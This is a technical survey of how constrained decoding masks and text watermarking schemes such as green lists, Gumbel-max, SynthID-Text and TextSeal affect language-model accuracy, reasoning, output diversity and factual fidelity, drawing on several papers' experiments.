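Under certain conditions, masking cannot lower accuracy at all. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, a different group from the one that proposed min-p, prove this for a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning. Let *y*\* be the correct answer, written in the required format with *T* tokens, and let *Z* with index *t* be the share of probability that the mask keeps at token *t*. Renormalising divides the probability of each token by its *Z*, so

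$$ P_{\text{mask}}(y^*)=\frac{P(y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_T}\;\ge\;P(y^*) $$

The inequality holds because no *Z* can exceed 1. If the correct answer has two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 80%, the model produces it 48% of the time. A mask that removes 20% of the probability at the first token and none at the second raises this to 60%.

This is consistent with the example with A and B. Suppose the answer that begins with B is correct. The model gives it in 10% of attempts with or without the mask, so masking does not lower accuracy. The mask turns almost all the invalid outputs into the wrong answer that begins with A. A developer who worked without the mask, discarded invalid outputs and tried again would get the correct answer 92% of the time. Masking is therefore harmless compared with a single unmasked attempt in which invalid output counts as a failure, but it can be much worse than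 retrying.

The proof assumes that a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero, and this rule has a large effect on the experiments. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to solve the GSM8K word problems inside a JSON object, it scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. Only 0.2% of its unmasked JSON outputs passed the parser, the program that reads the answer. The model could still do the arithmetic, since it scored 82.9% without a mask when it could reason in ordinary text first. Nguyen and colleagues also count valid JSON as a failure if the model wraps it in the marks that display computer code, although they acknowledge that this may seem harsh. The rule is reasonable for a company whose software would crash on such output, but not for an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can solve the problem.

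The proof also holds the reasoning fixed, so it does not cover a model that has to reason inside the format. The same division by *Z* would work for a complete output, including the reasoning, but again only if every output outside the format counts as wrong. If a correct answer reached through reasoning the format forbids would have counted, the constraint can raise or lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about constraints that keep some good lines of reasoning and exclude others.

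Under any scoring rule, a mask can change the success rate by no more than the share of unmasked outputs that break the format. Sampling with a mask is equivalent to drawing each token without one and redrawing whenever the token is forbidden, so the masked text differs from the unmasked text only if the unmasked text would have broken the format. If 98% of a model's outputs obey the format without a mask, adding one can raise or lower accuracy by at most two percentage points.

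### A format with no room for reasoning

The cap allows very large losses when the format excludes almost everything a model would normally write. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a strict enough format limits which problems any model of the usual design can solve. Its example is the problem of deciding whether one point can be reached from another on a map of one-way connections. If the grammar accepts only "0" or "1", the model must answer with its first token.

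A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of calculations in sequence before it writes each token. Earlier work showed that everything it can compute in one such pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. The map problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, and lies outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are equal, which researchers widely believe they are not. The same limit applies under any grammar with a finite list of outputs, because the model then gets only a fixed number of passes, however large the map is.

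The limit disappears when a model has room to write down each intermediate result and use it in the next pass. For any step-by-step procedure, there is a transformer that can carry it out this way, using about one token per step. Banerjee and colleagues show that a grammar can preserve this ability by letting the model reason before it gives a correctly formatted answer.

The proof concerns what is possible for maps of unlimited size, so a particular model may still answer small cases correctly in one pass. The second half of the proof uses a specially constructed model that no one has trained. The theorem also does not cover grammars that accept infinitely many outputs, such as one for a JSON object with an unrestricted text field for reasoning, so it does not explain losses in that format.

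Banerjee and colleagues' practical method, CRANE, lets the model write freely and turns the mask on only between two marks that surround a formula. They tested it on word problems in which letters replace the numbers:

| Model | Masked formula only | Free reasoning, no mask | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 30% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13% | 21% | 31% |
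| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 42% | 42% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 43% | 46% |

The outputs in the first column averaged between 17 and 36 tokens, too short to include any reasoning steps. Yet two of the five models did as well this way as with free reasoning, so the theoretical limit did not hold them back on these problems. The 600-token cap was also tight for models such as QwQ-32B that normally reason at length.

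In a second test, models translated English arguments into formal logic. The grammar let them reason in comments, and here masking from the first token beat free text. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32% without the mask, 39% with it, and 46% with CRANE. The mask raised the score because the logic program could read 86% of the formulas, up from 57%.

### The dispute over what formats cost

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute. It tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and found that reasoning got worse as the format became stricter. On a task that joins the last letters of several names, JSON mode, a provider setting that guarantees valid JSON, did much worse than a prompt that merely asked for JSON. Every GPT-3.5 Turbo response in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field, so the model gave its answer before working through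 the problem. JSON mode helped on some classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels.

Some of the largest losses happened without any mask. When the prompt also named the fields to fill in, Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 87% to 23%. Parsing errors probably explain most of this fall, since 60% of the model's JSON answers on GSM8K failed to parse, but Tam and colleagues conclude that they were not the main cause of the losses overall.

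Their later test of GPT-4o mini separated the request from the enforcement more clearly:

| Task | Free text | Format requested | JSON mode | Fields enforced by a grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% | 91.7% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9% | 81.5% | 76.4% | 81.8% |
| Last letters | 83.1% | 84.7% | 76.0% | 86.1% |

Enforcing the fields gave a higher score than requesting them on all three tasks. Scores varied by up to ten points between prompts, so the small differences mean little, but the table contains no evidence that strict enforcement was the problem.

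The company .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines, published a reply, *Say What You Mean*, in which Kurt said that Tam and colleagues' paper made "very serious accusations" about structured generation. Nguyen and colleagues summarise the objection as a claim that the comparison between constrained and unconstrained output was unfair. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Constrained Decoding*, later reported faults in Tam and colleagues' prompts. Some told the model to pick one of "four" choices and then listed seven. Some worked examples for the shuffled-objects task had nothing to do with objects, including one that gave the sentence "The Norwegian man was boring" and the answer "race".

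Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, ran the comparison that the earlier work lacked. They kept the format request in the prompt the same and turned the mask on or off. Their ten models answered competition mathematics, graduate science questions and logic puzzles in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. These are the average changes from free text, in percentage points:

| Model | Free text | Format requested, no mask | Format requested and masked |
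|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

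In a matched comparison across the first six models, which have public weights, requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it without the mask. Even perfect grammar-aligned decoding could therefore recover only a small part of the average loss.

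Some losses were larger than the average. For mathematics in JSON, adding the mask increased Qwen3-32B's loss from 6.8 to 12.7 points and SmolLM3-3B's from 11.9 to 22.8. These results seem to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' proof because Lee and colleagues score answers differently. If an output failed to parse, they looked for the answer in other ways, and they used a language model to judge the mathematics answers, so a correct answer in broken JSON could still count. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, so it would have looked like a large improvement under the stricter rule, which counts only valid outputs.

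Asking for a format seems to do harm mainly by changing how much the model writes. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, typically by about 160 tokens. Correct answers became wrong least often when the length barely changed, and more than 40% of the time when it changed most, in either direction. This held with and without the mask. Small details of a format can matter too. *Lost in Space* (2025) warns that developers may unintentionally choose patterns unlike those the model was trained on, and finds that smaller models are more sensitive to this.

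Three of the four closed models lost little or nothing on average when the prompt only asked for a format. These are smaller, cheaper models from only three companies, and outsiders can't tell whether special training made them robust. Formatting sometimes helped. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano gained 7 to 14 points without a mask, apparently because filling in the fields made it work through the clues more reliably.

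GPT-5.4-nano is also the severe exception under masking. It did at least as well in JSON as in free text, but on mathematics it lost 59 points in XML and 29 in LaTeX. Its outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." On an identical masked XML prompt, the older GPT-5-nano scored 86.7%, against 29.5% for GPT-5.4-nano. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training for structured output concentrated on JSON. By the cap derived earlier, a mask can lower the score by 57 points more than the request alone only if at least 57% of the unmasked outputs broke the XML grammar, or if the provider's setting changes something besides the mask.

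Nguyen and colleagues then tested eleven open models in *Constrained Decoding* and split the mask in two. A format mask enforces only the JSON structure. A validity mask adds what the question itself reveals about the answer, for instance that joining the last letters of four names must give exactly four letters. On that task, the scores were:

| Model and place of reasoning | No mask | Format mask | Format and validity mask |
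|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, inside JSON | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, inside JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, before JSON | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before JSON | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format mask makes no difference for some models and raises others from near-zero scores, which is consistent with most of its benefit coming from making answers readable. The validity mask can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. In one case, the model's reasoning correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". When the mask required four letters, the model wrote "oyaa". The mask does not contain the answer, but ruling out an invalid one can lead the model to write the answer its reasoning supports.

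None of these experiments supports the broad claim that enforcing a format destroys reasoning. Asking for the format usually lowers accuracy more than the mask that enforces it, and the mask's measured effect depends on whether a correct but badly formatted answer counts. There are large exceptions, so a developer still has to test the particular model with the particular format.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

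If models do worse because they have to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. Lee and colleagues tested two ways of doing this with the open models. In the first, the model answered in free text, then rewrote its answer in the required format in a second pass. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved scores in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, by 6.8 points on average, and worsened them in two. In the second, the model reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before writing the formatted answer. This improved scores in 43 combinations and worsened them in 11.

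The two-pass scores were sometimes higher than the free-text scores, by seven or eight points for two models on the science questions. The second pass must therefore do more than copy the answer. It may correct mistakes or turn a vague conclusion into one of the four permitted letters. It also roughly doubles the number of tokens.

Separating the task from the formatting also helped with writing. When Qwen3-32B had to write directly in LaTeX, a language model rated its essays and stories 6.8 points lower. The drop remained after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands, so the markup alone did not explain it. Writing the text first and converting it to LaTeX afterwards reduced the loss to half a point. The hidden scratchpad did not help here, perhaps because the model could plan in it but still had to write the final text in LaTeX.

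Nguyen and colleagues' method, In-Writing, needs only one pass. The model writes freely until it produces the marker that would normally end its answer. The software then turns on the mask, and the model adds a short JSON object with the final answer, using 5 to 20 extra tokens. When an opening brace could also turn on the mask, the mask often interrupted the reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than 30%.

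With format and validity masks in both cases, *Constrained Decoding* allows a comparison between reasoning inside a JSON field and reasoning before the JSON begins:

| Model | GSM8K, inside | GSM8K, before | Last letters, inside | Last letters, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 9.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 2.0% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 56.6% |
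| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 91.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 88.9% | 92.8% |

Reasoning first helps the weaker models most, but Qwen3-8B does slightly better on the last-letters task when it reasons inside the JSON field. Output length may again partly explain the differences. On the same task, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 73 tokens inside JSON and 157 when it reasoned first. The two methods use different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, but developers can still use it to choose the safer arrangement.

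Some of the benefit comes from how the evaluator finds the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* compared three ways of extracting GSM8K answers from the same Llama 3 8B reasoning. Searching for the words "answer is" gave a score of 66.2%, using a larger model to read the text and extract the answer gave 74.7%, and In-Writing gave 77.9%. An evaluator could easily mistake the nearly 12-point gap between the lowest and highest scores for a difference in mathematical ability.

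### Constraints on words and on the reasoning itself

A mask can restrict vocabulary instead of structure. Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", and then banned both words. The mask allowed only ten substitutes, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". The models could still do the task, but less well:

| Model | Original labels | Substitutes only |
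|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.6% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 94.6% | 85.8% |

Guessing would score about 50% if the two kinds of review were equally common, so the models kept most of their ability despite the ban. The loss of six to nine points has at least two possible causes. The prompt still told the models to use the banned labels, and the substitutes may not be equally natural descriptions of a film. A model that would have written "Negative" almost every time gives the substitutes tiny probabilities, and after renormalising, small differences between them determine the answer.

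Banning a word can change the content when the word has no good substitute. According to *Thinking Before Constraining*, CRANE's grammar for formulas did not include the function that rounds a number to the nearest integer. Models instead used a permitted function that cuts off the decimals, which would turn 2.7 into 2 rather than 3. Some of the resulting formulas were therefore wrong, even though all of them were valid under the grammar.

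Constraints can also dictate how a model reasons. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", a phrase well known for improving reasoning. On the 2026 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B rose from 14.8% to 16.7%, Qwen3-8B from 12.2% to 13.3% and Qwen3.5-27B from 81.9% to 84.3%, while Qwen3.5-4B fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Judging by the spread over nine runs, each gain is about the size of the uncertainty and the fall is about three times the uncertainty, so the clearest effect was harmful.

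Banning words such as "wait" is a constraint of the same kind. Suppose a model has just finished a step and would continue with "Wait" 60% of the time, "Actually" 10% and "So" 30%. The first two lead to a check. Without "Wait", "Actually" rises to 25% and "So" to 75%, so the chance of a check falls from 70% to 25%. This saves tokens if the step was right but makes a repair less likely if it was wrong. The ban also has to cover every form of the word, because "Wait" and "wait" are separate tokens. Inserting "Wait" did harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but removing it wouldn't necessarily help, since a model's own checks may come where there is reason to doubt the step.

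An operator can likewise force a bilingual model to reason in one language by masking every token that contains characters of the other script. Numbers and formulas stay available, so the mask acts only where the model would have switched languages. To test such a ban quickly, the operator can apply the earlier cap by running the model without the mask and counting the answers that contain anything it would forbid. If 3% of the answers switch languages, the mask cannot change accuracy by more than three points. The cap doesn't help with banning "wait" in a model like Zhang and colleagues' RL version, because most of its answers probably contain the word. Only a direct comparison with and without the ban can show whether the model needs the word to answer correctly.

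## Watermarks in generated text

A watermark influences the choice among allowed tokens, whereas a mask forbids some tokens. This leaves a statistical trace that helps people recognise machine-written text and helps some companies meet legal duties to mark it. Anyone with the operator's secret key can test a text for the trace without running the model, and readers without the key should notice nothing unusual. Whether marked text is as accurate as unmarked text depends mostly on how strongly the operator applies the watermark and how much freedom the model had in choosing its words.

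### Three ways to mark a text

Before choosing each token, the best-known schemes use the secret key and the last few tokens, often three or four, to compute a number for every candidate token. These numbers look random, but the same key, preceding tokens and candidate always produce the same number, so a detector with the key can recompute them from the finished text.

Kirchenbauer and others proposed the green-list scheme in 2023. It uses the numbers to divide the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, with a new division at each token, and adds a fixed bias δ to the logits of the green tokens. If *g(v)* is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, the new probability is

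$$ q(v)=\frac{p(v)\,e^{\delta g(v)}}{\sum_u p(u)\,e^{\delta g(u)}} $$

The detector counts green tokens, which make up about half of an unmarked text and more of a marked one.

Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 90% but is red, and all the other tokens are green. A bias of 2 multiplies the green tokens' combined weight by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises it from 10 to 74, while the correct token's weight stays at 90. After rescaling, the correct token has a probability of about 55%. If it starts at 99.9%, the same bias lowers it only to about 99.3%. A bias of 5 would lower 90% to 6% and 99.9% to 87%.

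The worst case is when only a rival token is green, but the correct token is green just as often. With a single rival, there are four equally likely colourings. A correct token with a probability of 90% stays there when both tokens have the same colour, falls to 55% when only the rival is green, and rises to 98.5% when only the correct token is green, for an average of 83%. A probability of 90% has little room to rise, so the gains are smaller than the losses, and the watermark shifts probability toward unlikely tokens even when averaged over all keys.

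Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner's Gumbel-max scheme, also from 2023, leaves the probabilities alone. Ordinary sampling already needs random numbers to pick a token, and this scheme takes them from the key instead. Each candidate *v* gets a number *R* between 0 and 1, and the software picks

$$ \arg\max_v\; R_v^{\,1/p(v)} $$

If "tea" has a probability of 90% and its number is 0.5, its result is 0.46. "Coffee", with a probability of 10%, needs a number above about 0.93 to beat that. Averaged over all possible numbers, the scheme picks "tea" exactly 90% of the time. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a watermark from Meta, gives the general proof. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *R*) for the tokens in the text, where *R* is each token's number. Unmarked tokens score 1 on average, and marked ones score more because the scheme tends to pick tokens with high numbers.

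SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, holds a tournament. The software draws candidates according to the model's probabilities and pairs them off. In each round, every token has a score of 0 or 1 from the key. The higher score wins the match, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners meet again with new scores, and the last one left becomes the next token. In practice the software calculates how each round changes the probabilities *q* without drawing the candidates:

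$$ q'(v)=q(v)\Big(1+g(v)-\sum_u q(u)\,g(u)\Big) $$

If "tea" has a probability of 90% and "coffee" 10%, a round lowers "tea" to 81% when only "coffee" scores 1 and raises it to 99% when only "tea" does. If both score the same, nothing changes, so the average remains 90% and SynthID is distortion-free. An operator can strengthen the mark by putting more than two candidates into each match, but SynthID is then biased because the gains and losses no longer balance. With five candidates, "tea" falls to 59% when only "coffee" scores 1 and rises to almost 100% when only "tea" does, and the average over all four combinations of scores is 85%.

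### Why entropy governs the mark and the harm

A watermark needs tokens at which the model is undecided. Under Gumbel-max, if the model gave the chosen token a probability of 1/*m*, that token's average score is

$$ 1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1m $$

A token that the model was certain to write scores 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text. One of two equally likely tokens averages 1.5, and one of four averages about 2.1. The random variation in the total score grows with the square root of the text's length. If every token is a choice between two equally likely options, a text of 100 tokens scores about five standard deviations above unmarked text. If only one token in ten is such a choice and the rest are certain, the same separation takes 10,000 tokens.

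Much real text is closer to the second case. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, report that Llama and Mistral models on routine tasks give their top token a probability of at least 50% more than nine times out of ten. They also show that when a distortion-free scheme's detector scores each token 0 or 1, the most separation the scheme can guarantee is proportional to the probability left for tokens other than the top one. That maximum is five times smaller when the top token has a probability of 90% than when it has 50%. Code and short factual answers are therefore hard to watermark.

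The operator can respond by improving the detector, which doesn't affect the text, or by strengthening the mark. Sander and colleagues improve the detector by giving more weight to tokens with high entropy, which they estimate by running a model over the finished text. In one test, this lowered the median probability of an equally high score arising by chance from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 160 million when they estimated entropy with the original model, and to 1 in 1.6 million with a much smaller one. Strengthening the mark, which Tsur and colleagues call tilting, also improves detection, but the watermark is then no longer distortion-free.

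The harm depends on entropy for the same reason. A bias of 2 can turn a 50–50 choice into 88–12, but it barely changes the probability of a token at 99.9%. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices between tokens with similar probabilities, including some that can determine the whole answer. This is harmless when the choice is between "begin" and "start", but may do harm when it is between two diagnoses. When a text has few such choices, a high detection rate requires a bias strong enough to displace tokens to which the model gave a fairly high probability.

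### Where the distortion-free guarantee stops

"Distortion-free" has two definitions, which Sander and colleagues take from the paper that introduced SynthID-Text. For one token, the average runs over the random numbers *r*. For a whole response *y* to a prompt *x*, it runs over the keys *k*:

$$ \mathbb{E}_r\big[P(v \mid r)\big]=p(v) \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_k\big[P_k(y \mid x)\big]=P(y \mid x) $$

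A scheme can preserve the distribution of each token without preserving the distribution of whole responses. Suppose the same three tokens appear twice in a response, and A and B are equally likely to come next each time. Ordinary sampling picks two different tokens half the time. Gumbel-max computes the same numbers both times, so it picks A twice or B twice. Each choice is still A for half of all keys, but the two choices never differ.

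This can cause loops, because if the chosen token leads the model back to the same three tokens, the scheme chooses that token again. The model's probabilities depend on the whole text and may eventually shift enough to break the loop, but the random numbers don't help break it as they do in ordinary sampling. Sander and colleagues had a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 solve 5,000 mathematics problems at a temperature of 1. They discarded solutions that never finished reasoning, repeated a passage three times or gave no correct answer. Of the unmarked solutions, 48.0% passed this filter, compared with 39.8% under Gumbel-max. The remaining Gumbel-max solutions were shorter, at about 2,400 tokens instead of 3,300 to 3,500, because the filter had removed the long repetitive ones.

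Both definitions also average over keys, but a deployed system may use one key for a long time. If a model answers a question correctly in 90% of ordinary samples, then with Gumbel-max it answers correctly every time under 90% of keys and incorrectly every time under the rest. Across many different questions, the contexts differ, so accuracy still averages about 90%. But if many answers contain the same few words, the key can bias them all in the same direction.

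With a fixed key and prompt, plain Gumbel-max produces the same text on every attempt, so pass@100 equals pass@1. For a problem that the model solves in 2% of ordinary samples, pass@100 falls from 87% to 2% under a randomly chosen key. An evaluator could also mistake the hundred copies for independent observations. SynthID keeps some real randomness in the choice of candidates, though more rounds leave less of it.

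The simplest fix for repeated contexts is for the software to keep a list of the contexts it has already used in a response and sample normally when one recurs. This restores the guarantee for the whole response, but it leaves those tokens unmarked and doesn't make separate attempts differ. TextSeal therefore adds a second key. At each token it uses the first key with 90% probability and the second with 10%, and the detector combines the scores from both. Two keys also allow a context to appear twice before the software has to sample normally. In the test with 5,000 problems, 47.0% of TextSeal's solutions and 48.2% of SynthID's passed the filter, about the same as without a watermark.

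Using two keys restores only part of the variety of ordinary sampling. When two tokens are equally likely, two attempts use different keys 18% of the time, and those keys yield different tokens half the time. The attempts therefore differ in 9% of cases, compared with 50% under ordinary sampling. If only one of the tokens is right, both keys yield the wrong one in a quarter of cases, and no number of attempts from that context will produce the right one. Long answers contain many points where more than one token is likely, so attempts can still diverge elsewhere. Sander and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of diversity may matter to people who generate many answers and keep the best.

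In *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) study a stronger guarantee called undetectability, which means that no efficient test can distinguish marked from unmarked output without the key, even after repeated use. Earlier undetectable watermarks that survive substantial editing need more entropy per token as the vocabulary grows. Theirs still needs entropy, but only one bit, equivalent to an even choice between two options, in each of a constant fraction of the tokens in a long passage. It survives the random replacement of almost half the tokens. The result is theoretical.

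### Evidence that the mark does little harm

The largest test, reported in 2024, compared live Gemini responses with and without SynthID-Text watermarks. Across nearly 20 million responses, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is good evidence that people did not find the watermarked responses noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because someone who asks for a date they don't know may not notice a wrong answer.

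Sander and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B with and without the TextSeal watermark on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, programming, knowledge and common sense, allowing up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning. At a temperature of 0.6, average accuracy was 70.6% in both cases. At a temperature of 1, which leaves more room for the watermark to influence the text, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without.

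The exception was HumanEval, the 164 programming problems first used to test Codex. The score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one, or six problems each time. Every problem that only the marked model failed had the same fault. The program used a type label such as "List" but left out the line that imports it. Sander and colleagues then repeated five of the benchmarks with five random seeds for the unmarked model and five keys for the marked one:

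| Benchmark | No mark | Marked | Marked, repeated contexts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 41.0 ± 1.2% | 40.6 ± 1.2% | 40.8 ± 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 95.9 ± 0.3% | 95.6 ± 0.3% | 95.9 ± 0.3% |
| HumanEval | 97.1 ± 0.9% | 97.6 ± 2.4% | 97.8 ± 0.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 ± 0.6% | 49.8 ± 0.4% | 49.7 ± 0.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.6 ± 0.5% | 87.1 ± 1.6% | 87.8 ± 0.6% |

Over five keys, the loss on HumanEval disappears. The spread between keys is larger than between ordinary seeds on HumanEval and MMLU, and it shrinks when the software skips repeated contexts. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a spread, but the pattern is what one would expect if the mark is harmless on average and individual keys are lucky or unlucky. A company that picks one key gets one draw from that spread. (MMLU scored only about 50% in the 12-benchmark comparison, with or without the mark, so the scoring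 method must have differed, and that comparison is weak evidence for MMLU.)

In a separate test, readers compared 6,000 pairs of short answers in five languages, written by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Three readers judged each pair. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the unmarked one in 620, and 79% were ties. Refusal rates were almost equal. The watermarked model used more tokens for reasoning, averaging 240 compared with 207. Sander and colleagues attribute this to chance, but the increase appeared in all five languages.

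At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the detector caught only 63% of these marked answers. The reassuring result therefore applies to a mark that goes undetected in more than a third of short answers. An operator who wants to catch nearly all of them would need a stronger mark.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, a study led from ETH Zurich, tested such strong marks on medical questions. They applied five watermarks to 11 language models and seven models that also read images, using 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams and another 2,000 with images such as X-rays. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models reasoned in writing before they answered. For each model and scheme, the researchers used the weakest setting at which the detector caught at least 99% of marked texts with a 1% false-alarm rate.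 In some cases, as with the distortion-free scheme DiPmark, no setting reached 99%.

Accuracy mostly stayed within the margin of error. To check the reasoning, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash look for invented terms, misused terms, contradictions and other faults. They did not tell it which answers were watermarked or which option was correct. Under SynthID, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell by 3.2 points, but the share of its answers that chose the right option despite at least one fault rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked models wrote "plutonium channels" instead of "potassium channels", and "pentaprazole" instead of "pantoprazole", a stomach drug. On the image questions, a small medical model, Lingshu-7B, lost only 2.1 points of accuracy under SynthID but invented 39 more terms per 100 answers.

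A physician who didn't know which model or watermark was involved checked 650 of the judgements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the physician and the judge agreed at 0.75 on invented terms and 0.42 on misused ones, so the counts of misused terms are less reliable. Occasional misjudgements can't explain such a large rise in faults, especially as the judge assessed marked and unmarked answers alike.

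The Phi-4 result does not describe distortion-free SynthID, however. To catch 99% of the texts, the researchers had to put five candidates into each match. Their full results show what happened to Phi-4 at weaker settings, including how often the judge found a confidently stated error:

| Candidates per match | Marked texts caught | Accuracy | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | – | 81.5% | about 12% |
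| 2 (distortion-free) | 48.4% | 81.2% | about 14% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | about 14% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 79.3% | 25.0% |

Most of the harm comes from raising the detection rate by the last few points. With two candidates, the loss of accuracy is negligible and confident errors hardly increase, but the detector misses half the texts. With a green list in the same model, errors instead rise steadily as the bias grows. With either method, a developer who checked only accuracy would see it fall by about two points and miss a doubling of confident errors.

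DiPmark, a distortion-free variant of the green list, did the least damage. It still raised the share of correct but faulty answers by a statistically significant 3.6 points in Phi-4, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points in at least five other models. A distortion-free scheme should cause no such rise when averaged over keys. Rieff and colleagues suggest that the rise may come from their use of a fixed key and from contexts that happen to receive the same numbers. Testing several keys, as Sander and colleagues did for accuracy, would show whether the rise persists.

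Strong watermarks hurt some models much more than others. Llama 3.1 70B lost less than two points of accuracy under every scheme, while OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model of the same size, lost 17.4 points under the green list and 11.4 under SynthID. In an experiment on three image questions, Rieff and colleagues began the answers with a misleading opening. Models usually recovered from it without a watermark, but watermarking lowered their accuracy by 14 to 25 points. Three questions are too few to establish a general rule, but the result suggests that a strong watermark can make it harder for a model to recover from errors as well as cause them.

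### Facts that were in front of the model

In October 2026, Ye and colleagues reported that watermarks also make models misstate facts supplied in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B read a short Wikipedia passage and answered a question about facts in it. There were 1,000 questions, divided equally among quantities, names and other identifiers, dates, and descriptions. The researchers compared each marked answer with an unmarked one to the same question, and subtracted the errors that the mark corrected from those it introduced. These are the net losses of accuracy, in percentage points, when the detector caught different shares of marked texts with 1% false alarms:

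| Scheme | 50% caught | 90% caught | 98% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 |
| Green list at undecided tokens only (SWEET) | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. The wrong answers were often fluent. One watermarked answer changed the case name "Doe v. Smith" to "Doe v. Smithson", and the watermarked sentence was more predictable under the model than the correct one. SWEET restricts the watermark to tokens above an entropy threshold, but this did not protect the facts because many of the tokens that stated them were above that threshold.

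The mark can cause such errors directly, by changing the token that states a fact, or indirectly, by changing earlier words so that the model attends less to the passage. To separate these effects, Ye and colleagues switched off the mark for tokens that carry facts and strengthened it elsewhere to keep detection at 90%. The green list's loss fell from 12.9 to 2.4 points, so most of the loss came from direct changes. When they also increased the model's attention to the relevant words in the passage, the loss fell to 0.9 points. The indirect effect mattered more in longer answers and caused most of the errors after about 70 tokens.

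The predictability of the answers explains the green-list losses. The unmarked answers had a perplexity of 1.45, meaning the model was on average as undecided as if it were choosing evenly among 1.45 tokens. Catching 90% of the watermarked answers took a bias strong enough to raise the perplexity to 13. Few operators would accept text this degraded, so the 12.9-point loss is more a warning about extreme settings than an estimate of what users experience.

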